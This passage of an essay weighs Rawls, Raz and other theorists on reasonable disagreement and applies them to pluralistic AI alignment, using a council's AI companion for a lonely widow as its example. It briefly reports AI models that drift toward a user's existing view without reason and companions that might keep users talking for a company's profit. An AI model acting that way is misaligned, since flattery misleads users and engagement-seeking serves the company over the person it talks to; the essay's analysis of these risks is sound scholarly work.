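If reasonable people rank real goods differently, a government needs some justification for acting on one ranking. The American philosopher John Rawls thought it shouldn't act on any one ranking when deciding the most basic questions. People who reason freely about how to live come to different conclusions, partly because the evidence is complicated and partly because they have had different experiences. *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) calls this disagreement the normal result of free institutions. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* summarises his conclusion that ending it would take oppression.

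Rawls wanted basic law to rest on reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably accept. The equal right to vote can be justified this way, but the standard excludes theories of human fulfilment, secular as well as religious. Rawls even excluded Mill's ideal of a life spent critically examining one's own aims, since some religious citizens reasonably reject it.

The rule applies only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so it probably covers a law on editing embryos but not a council's purchase of chatbots. If citizens honestly follow it when they vote, Rawls considers the result legitimate and binding, but he says this doesn't make it true. Of the three things a panel might achieve, he is describing how to settle what to do.

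PhilPapers' *Gerald Gaus* summarises Gaus's objection that free people also disagree reasonably about most of politics. If so, Rawls can't avoid the problem by asking people to agree on justice instead of the good life. Rawls did accept several conceptions of justice as reasonable, provided they all give priority to basic liberties. But a person who thinks an embryo has the same rights as a child believes that basic justice is at stake, and her opponents may call her reason religious. The two sides would then disagree about which reasons are admissible as well as about the law.

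Raz rejected the idea that governments should be neutral about what is good, as the British Academy notes in its memoir of him. He valued autonomy, meaning shaping one's own life through one's choices, but thought it valuable only in the pursuit of good ends, according to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009). People therefore need a range of worthwhile options, and many of these, such as playing in an orchestra, exist only if a society keeps them going. Raz concluded that the state may help sustain them. He opposed using the criminal law against bad but harmless ways of life, because prison destroys far more autonomy than it could protect.

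A state can follow Raz and still accept value pluralism. If friendship and understanding are goods that nobody can rank, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* suggests, the state can support both. Critics usually object that taxpayers then have to fund other people's ideals, and that officials may choose badly, as Bhutan's government did with its compulsory dress code. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* replies that a state can promote many valuable ways of life without relying on controversial rankings. The Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022) adds that perfectionists today generally don't want the state to promote a religion. These replies are fairly persuasive about parks and orchestras, but less helpful with AI companions, because residents disagree about whether the companions are worthwhile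 at all.

Raz wrote mainly about governments, so two of his entries in this table extend his argument to churches and companies.

| | What Rawls permits | What Raz permits |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Members may argue from any conception of the good. If they propose a law on basic rights, its supporters must in due course give reasons that all citizens could accept. | Members may conclude that a way of life is worthwhile and recommend spending public money on it. |
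| Church | It may teach its whole doctrine and need not elect its leaders, but members must always be free to leave. | It may promote its way of life, and the state may help if that life is worthwhile. The state may also ask whether members have enough real alternatives. |
| Company | It may build a product around a conception of the good, within laws that protect everyone's basic rights. | It may encourage users to do worthwhile things, but it may not manipulate them. |

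Rawls groups business firms with churches and universities as associations that don't have to run their internal affairs by political principles. This seems right for a small firm that sells a Catholic chatbot. It is harder to accept for a company whose model most schools and clinics use, since a pupil can't easily avoid it. Rawls denies that any private sphere is exempt from justice, so he could support laws to protect that pupil's freedoms, but he wouldn't necessarily require the model to be neutral about how she should live.

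### Majorities that accept the reasons but not the conclusion

Even people who agree on a standard can find it hard to reach a joint judgement. Suppose three panel members agree that the council should buy companions only if they both relieve loneliness and leave friendships intact.

| | Do companions relieve loneliness? | Do they leave friendships intact? | Do both hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
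| Widower | Yes | No | No |
| Student | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel's majority views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. One majority thinks that companions relieve loneliness and another thinks that they leave friendships intact, yet a majority also denies that they do both. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and Philip Pettit later named the general version the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent views from members, gives every member the same influence and treats every proposition in the same way.

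The panel can vote on the two reasons and accept what follows, which is a recommendation to buy companions, or it can vote only on the conclusion and recommend against buying them. Pettit favours voting on reasons when a group has to explain itself and act consistently over the years. Residents could then check the panel's reasons and hold it to them later. But it is odd for the panel to recommend buying companions when two of its three members think that would be a mistake.

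It might seem better to choose whichever method is more likely to be right, but that depends on the facts. Suppose each member has a 70% chance of being right about each reason, independently of the others. If companions really do both things, a majority of three is right about either reason with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

and right about both with probability 0.784² ≈ 0.61. If they vote on the conclusion instead, each member says yes with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so a majority does so slightly less than half the time. The same method gives the other cases.

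| What companions really do | Correct decision | Chance of it when voting on reasons | Chance of it when voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve loneliness and leave friendships intact | Buy | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of these | Don't buy | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | Don't buy | 95% | 98% |

A panel that votes on reasons is more likely to approve a good product, but also more likely to approve a bad one, than a panel that votes on the conclusion. The panel therefore has to decide whether it is worse to reject a good product or to approve a bad one. It might prefer to vote on the conclusion when considering embryo editing, which is hard to undo, and on the reasons when considering a one-year trial of chatbots.

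Members can also manipulate a vote on reasons. If the widower falsely says that companions don't relieve loneliness, the first majority disappears and he gets the outcome he wants. Whoever divides the question into reasons also has influence, because a different division can change the result.

People with different conceptions of the good may also disagree about the standard itself. A hedonist on the panel may think that relieving loneliness is enough, whatever happens to friendships, and so reject the standard the other members share. The panel could vote on the standard first, but then a majority would be deciding what a good life requires. If members vote only on what to buy, they don't have to agree on what a good life requires, but their decision gives the council little guidance about the next product.

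### Whom a consensus leaves out

Some critics think that looking for agreement is a mistake even when the voting rules work well. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that deliberation tends to reward people who speak calmly and in general terms, as they would in a seminar or courtroom. These people often have more education and status, while others may sound emotional or stay silent. Groups that look for a common good can also mistake the outlook of their more powerful members for everyone's. Young wanted deliberation to include other ways of speaking, such as storytelling, which can show people how a problem affects someone in a different position.

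The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued that every consensus reflects the balance of power at the time and excludes somebody, so better facilitation can't prevent exclusion. She thought democratic politics should give conflict a legitimate outlet, in which opponents fight for their views but accept each other's right to do so. She warned that if the main institutions insist that everyone already agrees, people who don't may turn to movements that treat their opponents as enemies.

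The cases give both of them some support. The consensus filter in Anthropic's 2023 experiment removed the statements that divided people, and an Amish member who objects before communion risks holding up the whole church. But the embryo jury heard much of the personal testimony that Young recommended, and jurors who wanted to wait were still in the minority, so being heard, though valuable, doesn't guarantee influence.

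Defenders of deliberation reply that a process can record dissent instead of hiding it. Courts have long done this, and people still cite Justice Douglas's dissent on Amish schooling. In Oregon, panels of about twenty citizens have studied state ballot proposals and written arguments for and against them, which the state sent to voters. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer suggest that each side aim to accept the other's values as legitimate, without having to give up its own.

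A record of dissent is only useful if it shows what people disagreed about. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project in which residents proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space good. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and the researchers used majority votes to turn people's comparisons of images into training data for an image generator. Many comparisons were neutral. A person might answer neutrally because they are unsure, see a fair trade-off or can't judge from a picture, and a majority vote hides these differences. Mushkani wants the people affected to be able to challenge the categories themselves. That would partly answer Mouffe, though somebody would still have to decide who counts as affected.

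### Four ways to go on disagreeing

**One approach is to agree on a short list of basic goods.** People who disagree about the best life may still agree on what nearly every life needs. Nussbaum's list is one attempt, and Rawls wanted everyone to have adequate means to pursue whatever aims they choose. Berlin more modestly held that the first public duty is to avoid extreme suffering. A short list could justify treating a fatal childhood disease or preventing a chatbot from encouraging suicide, but it leaves out many of the goods people care about most. The council could use it to conclude that isolated residents need some human contact, but not to decide whether a cheerful evening with a chatbot is a good substitute for a dull one with a neighbour. People can also reopen the argument over a single word, as the embryo jurors found with "serious".

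Britain's rule on embryo research is a good example of compromise. Some people think research on embryos is always wrong, while others see little harm in it at an early stage. In 1984 a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed allowing it for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this law in 1990. The limit gave scientists and families something definite to rely on, but neither side's principles require exactly 14 days.

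Compromises also tend to last only as long as the conditions that produced them. Rawls gives the example of Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, who tolerated each other while neither was strong enough to impose its faith. The 14-day limit barely restricted scientists while they couldn't keep embryos alive that long in the laboratory. By 2016 they nearly could, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on going further. People who had accepted the limit as a firm line could reasonably feel that the other side had accepted it only while it was convenient.

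**Communities can live separately, with a right to leave.** The Amish can give up telephones without asking anyone else to. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends a society of many such groups. He thinks a group's authority over its members is legitimate as long as they are free to leave, even if they would lose a lot by leaving and the group is illiberal. Governments then don't have to judge which ways of life are good, and people can compare the results.

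Susan Moller Okin replied that a formal right to leave protects people unequally. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling, marry earlier and learn to put others' wishes first, so they are less able to leave than their brothers. Their complaints also carry less weight because nobody expects them to leave. Property can also make leaving harder. Hutterites own their property in common, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that men expelled from a colony for joining another church had no right to a share of its assets, so they had to start again with almost nothing.

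Leaving can also affect those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out that the most dissatisfied members are often the first to go, which deprives a group of the people most likely to demand change. But a credible threat to leave can make leaders listen.

A real right to leave seems to require at least some education, knowledge of other ways to live, and enough money to start again. But if the state guarantees these, it interferes with the community and relies on its own view of what every child needs. So separation can't fully replace a short list of basic goods. It also works badly for technologies that affect people who don't use them. If other parents edit their embryos, a family that refuses to do so can still suffer the loss of solidarity that Sandel feared.

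The council's panel could publish its disagreements along with what it agreed on. Its report could say that all 21 residents wanted more human contact for isolated people, that 17 would fund visitors first, and that four thought putting visitors first dismissed the comfort some people get from a chatbot. The council would know which part of its policy had broad support, and a later panel could see what to reconsider. The eighty-year-old woman's son could read both arguments and judge which fits his mother.

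The main drawback of publishing a disagreement is that it doesn't decide anything. The council still has to spend its money, and the four residents still lose. A report can also make members less willing to change their minds if they feel they have to defend what they said in public. Readers who ask an AI model to explain the report may not get a fair account of it either. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) reports a small test of two AI models, which tended to shift towards the user's view on contested questions without a good reason. If the son asked such a model about the panel's report, he might hear mainly that the side he already favoured was right.

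## From public judgement to the goals of an AI system

A citizens' panel can report that its members disagree, but a company training a chatbot has to choose how the chatbot behaves, such as whether it mentions other people when a lonely user says she would like to talk all evening.

### Fair principles instead of the true theory

Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should settle such questions by looking for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than by trying to find the true moral theory. No current theory is likely to be the whole truth, because each either leads to conclusions that are very hard to accept or leaves too much open. Even a developer who found the true theory would have no reliable way to convince everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would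 mean imposing it on them.

He suggests three ways to find them. Developers could start from principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. But people agree most about rights that forbid harm, and those give little guidance on how an AI companion should treat a lonely person. Developers could also ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone who might turn out to be the eighty-year-old woman, her neighbour or a shareholder would probably reject a companion designed to keep her talking for profit, but might still not know how strongly it should encourage her to see other people. Finally, people could discuss and vote on the principles, which would give the result some legitimacy even among those who lost the vote.

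Gabriel thinks the debate about whether values are objective matters less here than one might expect, because developers can only align a model with somebody's beliefs about value. A realist and an expressivist could therefore run the same public process. But he warns against tying AI closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices and ours may be doing so too. This warning is in tension with his main argument, because the principles most people endorse today will include any mistakes they share. The best remedy is probably to make the rules easy to revise.

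### Preferences and roles

In practice, developers often start from people's preferences. Many training methods assume that a person's choices show what she values, apart from some random error. In a common version called Boltzmann rationality, the probability that she chooses option *c* is proportional to

exp(β × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is the value she expects from it and β measures how reliably she picks the better option.

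Suppose the woman spends three evenings out of four with her companion and the fourth with her neighbour. The ratio of 3 to 1 implies that

β × (*U*(companion) − *U*(neighbour)) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

If β is 1, she values the companion more, by 1.1 units. If β is −1, she values the neighbour more by the same amount and reliably does the opposite of what she wants. The second explanation is implausible, but it fits her behaviour equally well. More realistically, she might value the visits more but dislike going out in the dark, which would also fit. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't let a system tell such possibilities apart.

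Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have deeper objections. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences change with circumstances, and a single number can't represent goods that have no common scale. They would align each system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it should agree on. A tutor, for example, would follow the professional ethics of teaching. Raters who help train chatbots already do something similar, because they judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one they personally want.

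This works best for roles that people already understand, and an AI companion's role is new. It could be compared to a befriending volunteer, who might try to help a lonely person make other contacts, to a friend, who might not, or to a radio, which has no duties. Choosing among these comparisons largely settles what the companion should do.

It is also unclear whose interests the companion should serve. The son may pay for it, the council may subsidise it, and the neighbour loses a visitor. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, asks whether a system is aligned *enough*, for whom and with what trade-offs. He adds that a system with the right goal can still fail if the people relying on it can't check what it does. The woman, for example, can't tell whether her companion keeps the conversation going for her benefit or the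 company's.

### From an assembly to a trained model

A citizens' assembly came close to considering this question in November 2025, when 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then drew 40 by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics. They didn't balance for loneliness, and a person who rarely leaves home is unlikely to volunteer for two weekends with strangers.

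The EPFL AI Center convened the assembly, and one of its professors gave the main introduction to AI. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and on average they left with a more favourable view of AI. This may be because they had learned more about it, but critics of AI might have taught them different things.

In their opening message, members urged everyone to keep human friends and avoid humanising AI, and pointed out that they had deliberated without using it. By the last day, they had turned their concern about human contact into proposals to hold local events and fund sports clubs, scouts, theatre and dance. They addressed their 20 proposals to society and to politicians, and none covers what a chatbot should tell a lonely user.

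Suppose a company invited them back to answer that. They might agree that a companion should encourage a lonely user to see people she likes, but should drop the subject if she asks and never make her ashamed of staying in. The table shows how this invented judgement would move through the remaining steps.

| Step | What the judgement becomes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | "Support the user's human relationships" | The company's policy staff |
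| Training | Of two replies, a grading model picks the one that better supports human relationships | Engineers, who choose the grader and the training conversations |
| Testing | A score for how often replies mention other people | Whoever designs the test |
| Revision | A new rule, if somebody notices a problem | Usually the company |

The written rule leaves out both of the members' conditions. Staff do have good reason to be brief, because a model specification covers a huge range of situations.

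The idea of *enough* gets lost in training. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn as much reward as possible, suits moral theories based on maximising something. It is less clear how to use it for goals that a person should meet and then leave alone. The members wanted the companion to mention other people now and then. But a grader that compares two replies at a time may prefer the one with more encouragement, even if it is the fiftieth reminder. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that a system trained to maximise raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

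The test could miss the problem, because a system can suggest that the woman call her sister without her ever doing so. Laukkonen and colleagues note that current tests of flourishing mostly grade single replies. They want studies that follow users long enough to show whether a system helps them develop or makes them dependent. Until such studies exist, they suggest measuring signs that appear sooner, such as whether a user feels more capable and more connected to others.

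Revising the rule only in response to complaints would tend to weaken it. A woman who feels nagged may well write to the company, but few users will write to say that the companion was so pleasant that they stopped going out. Gabriel thinks principles should be stable, meaning that people still endorse them after seeing them put into practice. The company could check this fairly cheaply by showing a few assembly members the shortened rule, some of the training comparisons and, with users' permission, a month of real conversations.

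### Three designs for disagreement

The example assumed the members agreed. Suppose instead that 60% of the public think an AI companion should encourage human contact, 30% think it should wait until the user raises the subject, and 10% think it should just be good company. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways to build a model for people who disagree like this, an approach they called pluralistic alignment.

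An *Overton* model, named after the range of opinions that people find acceptable in public debate, gives all the reasonable answers. This would suit the son, who could read the case for each approach before buying a companion. It would suit his mother less, because she wants a conversation and would get a survey of opinion about her loneliness. Somebody also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and could leave out the view of the 10%.

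A *steerable* model lets users or communities choose. The woman could ask for encouragement or turn it off. This respects her authority over her own life, but many people never change a default setting, so the company would still decide for them. People may also find it hardest to choose well when the choice matters most. After a bad month, for example, she might switch off the reminders because she had lost interest in seeing anyone. Researchers have also found that models adopt a requested perspective only to a limited extent.

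A *distributional* model reproduces the population's spread of views. It would encourage human contact in 60% of its answers, wait in 30% and do neither in 10%. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate public opinion, but not to one person who needs consistent company. If the companion drew its approach afresh each evening, the chance that it would treat her the same way all week would be only

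0.6⁷ + 0.3⁷ + 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.03.

The company could instead give each user one approach permanently, but then her treatment would depend on luck. In any case, Sorensen and colleagues found that standard training can make a model's answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion.

Vishwarupe and colleagues object to all three designs. A model can express every view across its user base while agreeing with each person it talks to. It might agree with one woman that people only let her down, and with another that she ought to ring her sister. A researcher who pooled the answers would find a good spread of opinion, though neither woman heard anything she didn't already think. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to admit the limits of any view they express, point out when other reasonable people would disagree, and change position only when given a reason. The companion could tell the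 first woman that her disappointment is understandable, but that many people in her position were later glad they had tried again. It should hold to this if she is merely annoyed, but reconsider if she explains that her last visitor stole from her.

### Many centres of oversight

Letting communities choose is also the main idea of *Positive Alignment*, a May 2026 paper by Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. They think some central control is workable for safety rules but not for rules about flourishing, because people's knowledge of what is good for them is local and people weigh competing goods differently. China takes the opposite approach and legally requires generative AI to follow the "core socialist values" that the Communist Party sets.

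Under their proposal, developers would supply general models that many other bodies could adapt and oversee. A profession, charity or local community could write down its values and turn them into a layer on top of the model. For example, a charity for widowed people could write a companion layer based on what its members wished they had heard in the first year after their loss. Members who disliked a layer could copy and change it, or leave. There would also be a market where a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and auditors would check whether a model behaved as its layer specified. Shangbin Feng and colleagues have built an early technical version, which connects small language models for particular communities to a general one.

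Laukkonen and colleagues hope to avoid paternalism by relying on consent. If the woman asks in January for a companion that will remind her about choir practice, its reminders in March are help she has authorised, even if she finds them irritating. This argument is persuasive for a few months, but less so if she has since thought about it and decided that she doesn't like the choir.

They also draw on full-stack alignment, the Meaning Alignment Institute's programme for designing AI systems together with the institutions and incentives around them. The argument is that nobody can write a goal that covers every future situation, just as nobody can write a complete contract, so laws, customs and markets have to fill the gaps. If a company earns more the longer people talk to its AI system, its staff will be under pressure to interpret a rule about human contact loosely. A council could reduce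 this pressure by paying the company a flat fee per resident, whereas changing the model would not reduce it.

If many communities each rely on their own AI layer, they may find it harder to understand one another. Laukkonen and colleagues propose shared technical protocols, which could help two AI agents make a deal but wouldn't help their owners understand why the other side gets different advice. Small groups may also lack the money and skill to write a layer, and would have to use somebody else's.

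A layer can also manipulate the people who use it. A seller could present constant company as a value, and the woman might not notice that her companion praised her for staying in. Auditors could notice, but if the seller chooses and pays them, they have a reason to be lenient.

The hardest problem is a community that restricts its own members, because some of them can't easily leave. If a fifteen-year-old's parents or church chose her layer and she wonders how other people live, the AI system she asks may steer her back. A rule that no layer could override, such as one requiring honest answers about how to leave, would help her. Laukkonen and colleagues accept something like this, because they suggest anchoring AI systems to values that at least don't rule out liberty and pluralism, but they admit that some cultures reject such values. A central body would therefore still have to make one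 contested decision about the good life, even if communities made the rest.

### When the categories are already fixed

Even a community that writes its own layer may have to use categories chosen by someone else. In June 2026 Mushkani argued that a system can offer diverse answers and still fail to be pluralistic if the people affected had no say over what it measures. He calls this ontological flattening, where designers turn something people understand in different ways into one technical category and treat that category as neutral.

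In one of his examples, 12 people rated how inclusive 60 places on 20 streets were, and researchers used a model trained on those ratings to score about 45,000 street images. A resident could dispute her street's score, but she would find it harder to dispute the assumption that a photograph can show whether a street is inclusive.

"Human contact" could go wrong in the same way if the designers of an AI companion counted visits and telephone calls. A devout widow might say that she is least lonely when she prays, and another woman might feel lonelier after lunch with a daughter who criticises her. An Overton, steerable or distributional model could offer both women several opinions about how much contact to have, all based on a mistaken idea of what they lacked.

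Designers have to simplify somewhere, and Mushkani accepts this if they record disagreement and let people challenge the result. His evidence is limited to 11 expert interviews and three of his own urban projects, and he doesn't claim to have validated his framework. But a company could meet his demand in practice by publishing what its test counts as human contact, recording who objected, and saying what would make it change the definition.

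### Advisory and binding processes

All of these proposals depend on whether anyone has to act on the results. In Mushkani's summary, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues distinguish advisory processes from binding ones. They also treat the power to start a process and the power to decide how decisions will be made as separate categories.

Public input on AI is currently almost entirely advisory. The Swiss organisers describe their assembly's proposals as a "working basis" for further thought. OpenAI adopted some of what its participants wanted and refused the rest. The votes in Anthropic's 2023 experiment came closer to being binding because a formula turned them into rules, but those rules applied only to a research model. In each case the organisers also decided when to ask and what to ask about.

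Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is advisory in the same sense. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a document of about eighty pages that explains how Claude should reason about ethics and which traits it should have, such as honesty, curiosity and care, with relatively few outright prohibitions. Religious and ethics leaders reportedly helped with it, but Anthropic issued it and can change it. A document about character may guide a model better than a list of rules in situations nobody foresaw, but it is harder for the public to check, because a caring companion might either keep the woman company or send her to choir practice. Laukkonen and colleagues want future versions to specify which parts of well-being a model should support and how it should balance conflicting ideas of the good life, and an assembly could help answer both questions.

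Companies have some good reasons not to promise to adopt whatever a citizens' panel recommends. Forty people chosen by lottery have no mandate from anyone else and may overlook a danger, and the company remains legally responsible for its product. But few people seem willing to leave these decisions to companies. In the Swiss survey, 10% of respondents trusted technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. A university ran the survey, which may have raised the figure for universities.

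Governments have tried ways around this. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion only made recommendations, but the whole electorate then decided in a 2018 referendum. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of them, and his government later weakened others. Such a promise is worth more if a government faces consequences for breaking it.

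AI companies serve users in many countries, so no single electorate could hold a referendum on a model's rules. *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (Davies) presents options for a worldwide process, developed through interviews and workshops in 2024. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) outlines several of them, including regional panels that feed into international summits, a central assembly chosen by lottery alongside self-organised local ones, and a network of local discussions that follow a common plan. All of these could show where people in different countries agree, but a company could still ignore the results.

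A company could start modestly by binding itself on one narrow question. It could promise to adopt an assembly's rule on when AI companions should encourage human contact, unless it publishes a specific safety or legal reason for refusing and lets the assembly's members reply. The company would keep the power to prevent a disaster, but it could not quietly drop the rule because it reduced the time people spent talking to their companions.

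### What assemblies should leave to others

Even a binding assembly would be the wrong body for some decisions. If a software update caused thousands of AI companions to tell users that their families don't love them, engineers would have to find the cause and withdraw the update within hours. Forty people chosen by lottery couldn't meet that quickly, and most couldn't diagnose the fault. Giving them the details might also help someone reproduce it on purpose.

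An assembly is better suited to the slower work before and after an emergency. Beforehand, it can decide which values matter most, how much risk is acceptable and what the company may do in an emergency. For instance, it might let the company switch off the companions, but only if someone telephones the users who live alone. Afterwards, it could examine whether the company kept within those limits. Its members would need access to the company's records, and would have to judge staff by what the staff knew at the time.

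This division of labour works less well when people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Engineers would recognise cruel messages as a fault, but they might not see one in a companion so agreeable that its users gradually stop visiting their neighbours, since the software would be working as designed and the users would say they were satisfied. Whether to treat that as an emergency depends on what makes a life go well, so an assembly should help decide in advance which changes in users' lives the company must watch for.
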